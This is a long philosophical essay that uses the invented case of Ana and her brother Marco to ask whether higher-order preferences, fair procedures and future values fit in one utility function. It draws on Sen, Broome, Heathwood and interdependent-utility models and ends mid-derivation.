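# Whether Preferences About Other People's Welfare, Fair Procedures and One's Own Future Values Fit in a Single Present Utility Function

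## What does it mean to say that a wish is already in your utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the outcome with the higher number or, under risk, the option with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe everything a person wants in one format, and their examples are mostly about money, holidays and the weather. But people also have wishes about wants. Ana, an invented person, has three such wishes. She wants her brother Marco to get what he wants. She wants her family to settle its disputes fairly, including the present one over their late grandmother's house. And she wants her values to improve with age, so that at seventy she will care about better things than she does at thirty-five, although she cannot yet say what those things are.

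According to a common argument, an ordinary utility function can include all three of Ana's wishes. Her present utility function covers, by definition, everything she wants now, and she has these wishes now. They are therefore already in it, alongside her liking for coffee and her dislike of flying, and she doesn't need a second, higher level of values to hold them. The argument is directed against anyone who posits such a level, for instance by holding that a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes should overrule the desire for them. A defender of the argument would reply that the smoker just has two present wishes that conflict, and that one set of numbers can represent the weight of each.

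The bluntest statements of the argument come from internet forums on rationality and ethics. One participant, told that a person might care about what other people care about and about further things too, replied that these were all still preferences. Another proposed that each person's utility function has an indirect part, which responds to whether other people's values are satisfied, and thought the same device would work for someone who wants their own values to change. A third asked whether it wasn't a tautology that your current utility function is the utility function of your present self, and inferred that a desire to reprogram part of that function must already be a justified part of it. The tautology is hard to dispute, but the inference goes well beyond it, because neither "justified" nor "part of" appears in the tautology, and much of the dispute about Ana depends on what those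 words mean.

Another participant objected to that last comment, saying that people can be wrong about what they value, and that coming to believe you value something does not make you value it, just as coming to believe you are good at mathematics does not make you good at it. This objection does not refute the argument, but it limits it to the wishes Ana has, which may differ from the wishes she would report. If she says she wants Marco to have whatever he wants, and then tries to talk him out of every choice he makes, she has probably misdescribed what she wants.

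### How preferences become numbers

Decision theorists begin with comparisons, and the numbers come afterwards. Suppose Ana compares the options in some finite set. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she also finds C at least as good as A. The ordinal representation theorem, which opens the technical part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), ties these two conditions to numbers. A function u exists such that

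u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when Ana finds B at least as good as A

if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. There is no magic in this. Options that meet both conditions form a queue, possibly with ties but with no loops, and anyone can number the places in a queue.

Numbers of this sort record only the order of the options, so they are useless for comparing gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If we relabel the top option 10 instead of 5, the order of the four options stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better.

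In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more informative numbers by looking at preferences over lotteries. They added two axioms, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if Ana ranks B between A and C, she finds some lottery with only A and C as prizes as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two options survive when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third option. For example, if Ana prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice. (People who care about fair lotteries seem to break this axiom, and their case needs separate treatment.) They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected utility, which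 is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

The encyclopedia's example uses three holidays. Say Ana likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Amsterdam and Cardiff as prizes, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is

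1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

If Ana had been indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gave her a very small chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, she would have considered Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam. The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Once someone has picked the numbers for the bottom and top of the scale, Ana's preferences determine the other values.

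This freedom matters for her wish about Marco. His preferences fix his numbers only up to the same arbitrary choice, so the two sets of preferences together do not determine whether Cardiff means as much to him as it does to her. Cardiff could delight one of them and be merely the least bad option for the other, and they could still give identical answers to every question about lotteries. Anyone who wants to include Marco's utility in Ana's needs a rate for converting his units into hers, and it has to come from something other than their preferences.

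### Wanting to want

The usual vocabulary for wants about wants comes from the philosophy of free will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order one. His examples, discussed on a Pomona College course page, show that wanting a desire is not the same as wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants not to crave it, and wants his contrary desire to move him instead. Frankfurt called a wish about which desire should move you to act a second-order volition. He thought that having such volitions makes someone a person, and he called a creature that acts on its desires without caring which one moves it a "wanton".

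Of Ana's wishes, only the one about her own values fits Frankfurt's definitions, and it fits imperfectly. The addict objects to a specific desire he already has, while Ana hopes for desires she does not yet have and cannot name. Her wish about Marco concerns someone else's desires, and her wish about the family concerns what people should do when their desires conflict. The wider term "higher-order preference" covers all three wishes. It means a preference about a preference, one's own or another's, or about a way of dealing with preferences.

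A preference of this kind is easy to mistake for an ordinary one. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives the case of Amy, who comes home to undone dishes and is upset. She may be upset because the dishes are dirty, because her husband deliberately chose to leave them, or because she knows that he dislikes doing them and would dislike it even if he did them willingly. A clean kitchen would resolve her complaint about the dirt but not her complaint about what he likes.

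Ji, an economist, then shows that at least some preferences about preferences do fit into expected utility theory. In his basic model an observer ranks acts of choosing, each of which consists of an option x and the set A from which someone chose it. Under his axioms the observer's ranking has the form

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v records how the observer thinks the chooser ought to rank the options, and r(A) is the option in the set against which the observer measures the choice. Take an alcoholic who thinks that he ought to prefer coffee to beer, and let v be 1 for coffee and 0 for beer. If he measures himself against the best option available, choosing coffee over beer scores 0 and choosing beer scores −1, so he can feel guilt but no pride. If he measures himself against the worst option, the scores are 1 and 0. In both versions, having coffee when there was nothing else to drink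 scores 0, because that act tells us nothing about what he prefers.

In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, Ji (2026) relies mainly on an axiom called Relativity: for any two sets of options, one can find a choice from each such that the observer finds the two choices equally good. This axiom excludes any liking for the options themselves. Ji then adds that liking back and gives axioms under which an observer's ranking of choices reveals her preference about outcomes and her preference about preferences separately. In the 1970s, Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen investigated whether the standard theory can accommodate higher-order preferences, in work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as preliminary. Ji's result helps the case for yes, but it covers an observer who judges single choices, while Ana's wishes concern whole lives.

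### Writing the wishes into one function

To hold Ana's wishes, the things that her utility function ranks have to be big enough to contain what the wishes are about. So let it rank histories. A history is a full description of how things go, including what people come to want and how decisions get made, as opposed to the end state alone. Folding in a wish means representing it as a term in the person's present utility function over histories. The general form is

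U_now(h) = F(events in h, what others want in h, how decisions are made in h, what I later want in h).

Here h is a history and F is whatever rule turns the four ingredients into a single number. The subscript indicates that the ranking is the one Ana has today, even for histories in which her ranking later changes.

Decision theory ordinarily deals with events, such as Marco taking a job, a cousin getting the house or Ana learning the piano. If a utility function also covers what other people want, it can assign different utilities to Marco taking a job because he had longed for it and taking the same job because he could find nothing else. If it covers how decisions are made, the utility of the cousin getting the house can depend on whether everyone had a say or the eldest uncle simply announced it. Decision theory allows this. In the encyclopedia's account, an outcome may include the character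 of the act that led to it, such as whether the act involved a lie and whether the agent or someone else told it.

What Ana wants later also enters the function as a fact about the history. At thirty-five, she considers what values she would have at seventy and how she would have acquired them, then scores the history using only her present values.

The second ingredient is ambiguous. Suppose Marco could either teach or run a restaurant, and Ana has learned that he wants to teach. She might now want him to teach, or she might want him to do whichever of the two he wants. As long as he wants to teach, nobody could tell from her behaviour which wish she has. The two wishes differ over the histories in which he has changed his mind.

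| History | Ana wants him to teach | Ana wants him to do what he wants |
|---|---|---|
| He teaches and wants to teach | 1 | 1 |
| He teaches and wants the restaurant | 1 | 0 |
| He runs the restaurant and wants to teach | 0 | 0 |
| He runs the restaurant and wants the restaurant | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column Marco's wants make no difference, so F could drop its second ingredient. The values in the right-hand column depend entirely on whether his job matches what he wants. No function that scores his job and his desires separately and adds the scores can reproduce that column. Each job and each desire appears exactly once in the two good histories and exactly once in the two bad ones, so both pairs would have the same total. F therefore has to let the ingredients interact instead of giving each a separate weight, which makes "one more item in the utility function" a slightly misleading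 description of folding in.

A wish for whatever someone else wants also depends on that person wanting something. The forum post *Taking into account another’s preferences* describes a familiar stalemate in which one person asks what the other would like to do and the other answers, "Whatever you want." The post starts with the obvious formula, U′ = U + aV, which adds the other person's utility V, scaled by a factor a, to one's own utility U. This formula is circular if the other person makes the same adjustment.

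### Three claims in one sentence

When someone tells Ana that her wishes are "already in" her utility function, they may be making any of three claims, and people usually shift between these claims when they argue this way.

The most modest meaning is that some function of this form can represent Ana's choices. The theorems give the conditions for this, but how demanding those conditions are depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice behaviour. Ana's preferences are then automatically complete, since she will end up doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and a person may lack such a judgement. It is doubtful that everyone must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Ana may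 likewise have no settled view on whether losing the house by a fair procedure is better than keeping it by an unfair one. Letting the function fit any choices whatever would avoid this difficulty, but then it might not explain anything.

A stronger claim is that the function describes what Ana cares about. Her cousin Inês also wants Marco to teach, but because the town is short of teachers, whereas Ana cares about her brother's wishes. Their utility functions could still assign identical numbers to all the options they are likely to face. As the encyclopedia notes, expected utility theory alone cannot describe the reasons behind a preference. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a more general framework that can, in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option. Someone who favours folding in can fairly reply that Ana and Inês rank histories in which Marco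 has lost interest in teaching differently, so a function over enough histories does reflect the difference between them. But it may still not describe the reasons for that difference. A critic in one online discussion compared talk of a changing utility function to the remark that a body's centre of mass has moved, which can be true without mentioning the body.

The most practical claim is that Ana could decide by consulting the function. It would be enough for her to work out the relevant numbers when a choice came up, without having a number for every possible history in advance. For Marco's career, she can start by asking him what he wants. For her own values at seventy, she would have to compare histories by the desires she has in them, including desires she may be unable to imagine. She will still make choices that shape those desires, and a theorist could fit numbers to the choices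 afterwards, but that would be little help to her when she has to choose.

One of these claims can be true of a wish while another is false, and a claim that holds for one of Ana's three wishes may not hold for the others. The harder questions about folding in, including those about siblings who defer to each other and values that nobody can foresee, test all three.

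## Does a utility function that can represent any choice explain anything?

When someone's choices seem not to fit any utility function, a defender of the theory can describe the options in more detail. Suppose Ana turned down a job in March and accepted the same job in June. She reversed her ranking if the options are just "job" and "no job", but not if they are "a job while her grandmother was dying" and "a job after the funeral". Folding in relies on the same kind of redescription, since histories are outcomes described in full detail.

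The extra detail is often correct, and Ana did care about being with her grandmother. But adding detail works equally well for choices that make no sense. A theory that can accommodate every possible choice this way rules nothing out, so it is hard to see how it could explain why Ana chose as she did.

### The guest who takes the second-largest slice

A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. If the plate holds a large, a medium and a small slice, he takes the medium one, but if the large slice is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the slices alone can produce both choices, since he picks medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. He violates what economists call contraction consistency, the condition that if you choose an option from a set, you should still choose it when other options are removed.

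The economist Amartya Sen used cases of this kind in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Once we know that the guest is being polite, his choices look orderly, and we can easily write a utility function for them. If the slices have sizes 3, 2 and 1, his utility is the size of the slice he takes, minus 2 if it is the largest on the plate.

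| Slice | Score with all three on the plate | Score with only medium and small |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 − 2 = 1 | not available |
| Medium | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Small | 1 | 1 |

The function ranks slices together with the circumstances in which he takes them. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, called the slice alone a culmination outcome, and the slice together with how the guest came to have it a comprehensive outcome. Preferences may depend on the process, including who makes the choice. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host put him in it, but he won't rush to take it himself. In Ana's wish about her grandmother's house, the culmination outcome is that the cousin has the house, and the comprehensive outcome is that he has it after everyone had a say.

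The polite guest's function explains something because it has implications for cases nobody used to construct it. If the host hands him the large slice, he has not taken it, so he loses no points and should enjoy it. If the plate also holds a huge slice of size 10, he should take it, since 10 − 2 is still far more than any other slice would give him. A guest who followed a strict rule against taking the largest slice would leave it. We could represent the strict guest too, with a deduction bigger than any possible difference in size, but he treats politeness as a limit on what he may do, whereas the first guest weighs it against the size of the slice. People can respect others' boundaries in either way.

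Sen also paid attention to the act of choosing because people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. Ana may have to vote on the house while she still has no view on whether a fair loss is better than an unfair win. For Sen, she can still count as maximising if she considers no available option better than the one she picks, even if she doesn't consider it the best. An observer who inferred a complete ranking from her vote would credit her with a judgement she never made.

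### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome used a different example to show a problem that redescription can cause. His target was followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself, however strange. *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (Broome 1993) defines a moderate Humean as one who also holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity.

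Maurice, whose story Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells, would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. (Going to Rome instead of climbing strikes him as cultured, so he can do that without shame.) With ≻ for "he prefers", his preferences are

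home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

This is a loop, so no utility function can represent it. Yet Maurice has given a sensible reason for each preference. The usual repair is to split staying at home into two outcomes, according to what he turned down:

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused mountaineering.

Now the loop is gone, and we can number the four outcomes from top to bottom.

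Filipović's example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return from his shares, shows why this should worry us. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. His preferences seem confused. But if we split Fiat as we split home, putting "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom, his preferences become transitive. The same method works for any loop A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, whatever the options are, because we can replace A with "A rather than B" at the top and "A rather than C" at the bottom. If every such split is legitimate, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. This is a serious problem for a moderate Humean, whose only requirements on preference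 are those of consistency.

After the split, transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer staying at home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. However, nobody can offer him that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, then by staying at home he would be refusing mountaineering. The remaining constraint therefore applies only to comparisons he can never act on. Broome concluded that Humeans must accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could choose between.

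Broome limited the splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his equivalent version, we may split outcomes as finely as we like but must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. If staying at home really is cowardly when Maurice could have gone climbing, he may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when he could not have. Herb may not split Fiat according to which other company is on the list, since that company's name does not affect his return.

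The remedy works only for someone who already has a view about which differences matter, and that is often harder to settle than in the case of cowardice. Filipović describes a variant in which Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. His feeling silly and Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is available are both unpleasant feelings that depend on a rejected alternative. If Maurice's feeling makes it rational to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, it is unclear why Herb's doesn't justify a similar distinction. But if feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice could reasonably ask why he should ignore something that bothers him.

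Ana's wishes easily pass Broome's test. It is rational to prefer that Marco teach because he wants to rather than against his will, and to care whether the family listened to everyone before giving away the house. But on Broome's view, we need a standard beyond Ana's present wishes to decide which differences between histories may affect her ranking, and her having a wish is not enough to meet it. The common argument for folding these wishes into one utility function was meant to show that no such standard is needed.

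### What a Humean can say

Humeans have tried to keep their position without listing which concerns are reasonable. The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking Maurice about the comparisons he can't act on. Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than climbing. If he would, his preferences are transitive after all. If he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed the loop and has no reason for it, they are irrational. So transitivity does rule out some preferences, but one has to ask Maurice to find out whether he violates it.

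Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this question would lead us to misjudge other people. Mauricette has the same loop as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's, though she would not prefer staying at home to skiing just because the alternative to home had been Rome. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but then everyone would have to go through all such hypothetical comparisons before anyone could call them rational. Filipović objects more simply that Herb can answer every one of Dreier's questions in a way that fits his preferences, and his investing is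 still just as silly.

Mamou's own defence of the Humean starts from decision theorists' assumption that the description of the outcomes in a problem already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice is irrational if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" fully describe his outcomes, but not if the full description mentions cowardice. He can't claim that both descriptions are full, and decision theory doesn't determine which one is. That requires a separate theory, which Mamou calls for but does not supply.

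A good reason to keep the two jobs apart is that we could never find a mistake in people's choices if we could adjust the description of their options afterwards. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. But when they are told that 400 people will die for certain, or that there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, most prefer the gamble. The two pairs of programmes are identical in deaths and probabilities. As Mamou points out, to conclude that people are inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about those deaths and probabilities, and not also about whether the description mentions saving or dying.

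I think Mamou is right about the division of labour, but Filipović explains why the difficulty remains. Herb would sincerely include the rival company in a full description of what he cares about. If his concerns determine both which outcomes count as different and how he ranks them, he will rarely count as inconsistent, because whatever made him rank Fiat in two places will also be a reason to treat it as two outcomes. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes unsplit and accept that transitivity is required in some domains but not others. That would let us criticise Herb without criticising Maurice. It would also mean that Maurice has no utility function over his three holidays, so anyone who wants to represent every wish in one function cannot accept this solution.

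A theory with finely described outcomes can still rule out some choices. Ji's formula for ranking acts of choosing, v(x) − v(r(A)), applies to outcomes described as finely as the ones that made Maurice's preferences consistent. In any one choice the set of options A is fixed, so the subtracted term is the same for every option, and a person who followed the formula would always pick the option with the highest v. That person could never choose in a loop, or as the polite guest does. The formula rules out these patterns because it restricts how the set may affect the ranking.

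### Moral theories as rankings

Moral philosophers have had a parallel dispute about right and wrong. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome ranks against those of the alternatives. Many people like the idea that bringing about the best outcome can never be wrong, but they reject particular conclusions of utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep the idea without accepting those conclusions, called consequentialising. Philosophers take a non-consequentialist theory, such as a version of Kant's ethics, and construct a ranking of outcomes that yields the same, or nearly the same, verdicts on acts.

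Dreier and Douglas Portmore are prominent defenders of this project, and Dreier has argued that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Suppose Ana must never lie, even if one lie would stop two relatives from lying. If all lies are equally bad, the outcome in which she lies ranks higher because it contains fewer lies. But if each person has a separate ranking, histories in which Ana lies can rank lower in hers than histories in which other people do, and if the ban is absolute, her lies can count as infinitely bad.

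If this works for every moral theory, then calling a theory consequentialist says nothing about it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that it always works. He defines consequentialism by the commitment to maximising the good, and breaks this commitment into conditions that some theories fail:

- **Agent neutrality.** Everyone must use the same ranking. A ban that gives each person a special concern with their own lies doesn't fit.
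- **No moral dilemmas.** Some act must always be permissible. A theory on which Ana does wrong whatever she does, because she promised the house to two people, doesn't fit, since any ranking of a few options has at least one at the top.
- **Dominance.** Roughly, the theory's verdicts in different choices must fit together as verdicts from one ranking would.

Brown's result depends on what counts as consequentialism, much as Broome's depended on what counts as a different outcome. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes the part about neutrality. It proposes assessing states from a first-person perspective. Everyone can then give the same low rank to the state "I lie", even though "I" refers to Ana when she considers it and to Marco when he does, so a single shared ranking could include the ban.

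Even where such a translation succeeds, it may match only the verdicts, not the reasons for them. If Ana gives her cousin the house because she promised to, Inês might do the same in her place because she gives a very low rank to histories in which she breaks a promise. The two would act alike in every case, but Ana would act because of what she owes her cousin, and Inês because of the quality of a history. Anyone who thinks these are different moral outlooks will not accept that the ranking has captured Ana's.

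### Ranking whole histories

Folding in requires a function over whole histories, and this makes the worry about emptiness as severe as it can be. In a 2018 post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah criticised the idea that because a sufficiently capable machine would maximise expected utility, it would also pursue goals. The objection, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises, is that every possible history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. For a creature with any fixed way of behaving, we can write

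U(h) = 1 if every act in h is what the creature would do at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. We can choose a utility function that gives the creature the maximum score whatever the world does to it. The creature is then a perfect maximiser of expected utility, although it isn't trying to do anything.

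We can write a function over histories that fits all of Ana's choices without knowing anything about her brother, her family or her hopes for old age, but we would first have to know what she would choose in every situation. The polite guest's function was different, because we used three slices and one deduction to make a prediction about a fourth slice. So the fact that a function fits Ana's behaviour is no evidence that her wishes are part of it.

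The axioms still constrain Ana at the level of histories, but only if she has preferences that go beyond her behaviour. Suppose she judged one complete history better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Her preferences would be intransitive, and adding more detail about what happened couldn't remove the loop, because a history already includes everything she turned down. But most comparisons between whole histories are like Maurice's comparison between mountaineering and having stayed at home after refusing Rome, in that no one could ever give her the choice. To learn how she ranks them, we would have to ask her. An economist who identifies preference with choice can't do this, so for such an economist the claim that Ana's wishes fit in one function over histories is close to empty. The claim has more content if preferences are judgements, though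 Ana may have made none about most histories. The same issue arises when a mother would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets her one treat than choose a child herself, and a theorist replies that a treat won by lot is a different outcome.

### Acting for someone else's sake

A utility function that is not empty, and that correctly assigns higher numbers to histories in which Marco gets what he wants, might still mislead us about Ana's reasons. Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's situation affects your own welfare. If Marco's misery makes Ana miserable, she has sympathy for him and benefits when she helps him. A person acts from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. If Ana would help Marco because she thinks she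 should, even though his misery would not upset her, she acts from commitment.

Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys and two apples, one large and one small. One boy tells the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this was unfair. The other asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The other boy then asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, and that he minds making a sacrifice the other boy was unwilling to make.

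A function over histories can capture some of this. If the histories also describe what Ana knows and feels, we can compare one in which Marco thrives but she believes he is failing with one in which he fails but she happily believes he is thriving. If she prefers the first, she cares about more than her own peace of mind. Sen doubted, however, that one ranking could describe a person's interests, welfare, choices and idea of what he should do all at once, and he called a person with only one all-purpose ranking a "rational fool". He proposed that people also rank the rankings themselves, for instance by how moral it would be to act on them. A defender of folding everything into one function could answer that Ana's attitude to each ranking is just another fact about what she wants. The function might then assign the right utilities, but we would still need to know which choices she made for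 her own benefit, and we couldn't work that out from the total.

Economists often treat what a person prefers as what is better for that person. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives a counterexample. He brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day, and so prefers this to a quick swish, but his dentist has hinted that he is wearing his teeth out. Most philosophers drawn to the view therefore restrict it to the preferences a person would have in ideal conditions, such as being fully informed.

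Self-sacrifice is a problem even for this version. The philosopher Mark Overvold imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and live happily. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) adds that the father would otherwise have lived a long and satisfying life, with spells of guilt that he would have learned to overcome, and his sons would have done a little less well. The father knows all this and prefers the shorter life. If the life he prefers with full information is the best one for him, he sacrificed nothing. Overvold argued that, since people who act voluntarily do what they most want, this view implies that nobody who knows the facts can sacrifice anything.

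Overvold's solution was to count only desires about oneself when measuring how well someone's life goes, which comes close to counting only personal preferences. Heathwood finds this too restrictive. If what you want most tonight is for your team to win, and it wins, the evening surely went well for you in at least that respect. He therefore counts all desires, but he judges each possible life by how far the father gets what he wants at the time, not by which life the father prefers. Stronger desires count for more, and frustrations are subtracted. The longer life contains decades of satisfied desires, which can easily outweigh the disappointment about college. It can therefore be better for the father even though he prefers the shorter one, so his death can be a sacrifice.

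Heathwood argues that a fully informed person won't always prefer the life with more satisfaction in it. In the example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares whether they do. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses toil because of what she wants now.

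Sacrifices that last only an evening are harder for Heathwood to explain, since they leave less room for future desires to tip the balance. Alice badly wants to go dancing but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If all evening she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, she may seem to get more of what she wants by being there. Heathwood says that this compares the wrong desires. To find out how good the disco would have been for her, we need the desires she would have had at the disco, including wanting to hear the next song and to keep dancing with whoever was beside her. She can know she would have had those desires without having them at the soup kitchen. An opponent could stipulate that she would have spent the whole night at the disco longing to be at the soup kitchen, but Heathwood argues that it is then much less clear that she gave anything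 up.

If Heathwood is right, Ana can include her concern for Marco in her present utility function and still make sacrifices for him, as long as nobody treats the function as a measure of how well her life goes. Heathwood has another reason to distinguish her utility function from her welfare. Ana might rank the same whole life above all the others at thirty-five and below them at seventy. Her utility function can be specific to the age at which she has it, but Heathwood thinks a life's overall goodness can no more be relative to an age than its length can.

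## Can two people each want the other to get what they want?

Ana wants her brother Marco to get what he wants. If his wants concern only himself, this is easy to include in her utility function. We work out how well a history satisfies him and add some multiple of that to her score. But Marco also wants Ana to get what she wants. To work out how well a history satisfies Marco, we now have to know how well it satisfies Ana, which itself depends on how well it satisfies Marco.

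Economists call this a system of interdependent utilities. Each person's utility depends on the utilities of others, so we have to solve for all of them together. Let x₁ measure how well a history satisfies Ana's personal preferences, which concern only her own life, and let x₂ do the same for Marco. Let a be the amount that each unit of Marco's utility adds to Ana's, and b the amount that each unit of hers adds to his. Then

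u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂
u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁.

Substituting the lower equation into the upper one gives

u₁ = x₁ + a·(x₂ + b·u₁) = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·u₁.

If we collect the u₁ terms on the left, we get (1 − ab)·u₁ = x₁ + a·x₂. So, as long as ab is not exactly 1,

u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab) and u₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁)/(1 − ab).

Suppose a history scores 10 on Ana's personal preferences and 4 on Marco's, and each sibling counts the other's utility at half weight, so a = b = 0.5. Ana's utility is (10 + 2)/0.75 = 16, and Marco's is (4 + 5)/0.75 = 12. These values are consistent, since 16 is 10 plus half of 12, and 12 is 4 plus half of 16. The pair is called a fixed point because it satisfies both equations at once.

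We can also approach the fixed point in rounds. Each sibling starts with their personal score, and in each later round their new score is their personal score plus half of the other's score from the previous round.

| Round | Ana | Marco |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 15.625 | 11.5 |
| Limit | 16 | 12 |

The echoes die away because each round trip from Ana to Marco and back multiplies them by ab, which here is a quarter.

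So far, Ana's wish fits into her utility function, because the solution contains only x₁ and x₂ and is therefore an ordinary function over histories. Marco's affection for Ana doesn't affect how she ranks histories, provided it is the same in all of them. Changing b changes the denominator, which multiplies all her scores by the same factor, so she still values a unit of x₂ at a times a unit of x₁.

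With three people it gets less tidy. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, describe a person who cares about someone whose own closest tie is to a third. Say Ana cares about Marco, and Marco and his girlfriend Lia care about each other, all at half weight. If we solve the three equations, Ana's utility is

x(Ana) + ⅔·x(Marco) + ⅓·x(Lia).

Ana may never have heard of Lia. This function ranks histories correctly, given what Marco feels, but it is a misleading description of what Ana cares about, and she could not use it to make a decision. Heifetz and colleagues prefer to leave the equations unsolved. In their version, each person acts on the others' well-being as she perceives it, and in equilibrium her perceptions are correct. Ana can then learn how Marco is by asking him.

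### When the equations go wrong

The siblings' equations gave sensible utilities because a and b were small. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) collects examples from earlier economists where similar equations fail to do so. In one, due to David Pearce, each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. Ana and Marco must then each be one unit better off than the other. No pair of numbers satisfies both equations, so Ana's utility function doesn't assign the history any number.

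In another example, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. This has two solutions, since both people can have utility 0 or both can have utility 1. Two people who love each other could spend the same evening both happy or both miserable, and either way each would have the right utility given the other's. Adding the couple's mood to the description of the history wouldn't solve this, because the description would then already contain the utilities we wanted to derive from it.

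A participant in an online discussion gave an extreme version of the same problem. Avery and Briar are lovers who care only about each other, and each takes the other's utility as their own. Their equations are u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁, which are true whenever both have the same utility, whatever its value. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) point out in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that equations like these contain no information about how well either person is doing. Similarly, if a couple planning an evening both answer "Whatever you want", each has a definite wish, but the two wishes together give no basis for choosing what to do.

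Pearce's strangest example has exactly one solution. Each person counts the other's utility double, so u₁ = x₁ + 2u₂ and u₂ = x₂ + 2u₁. Solving these gives

u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3,

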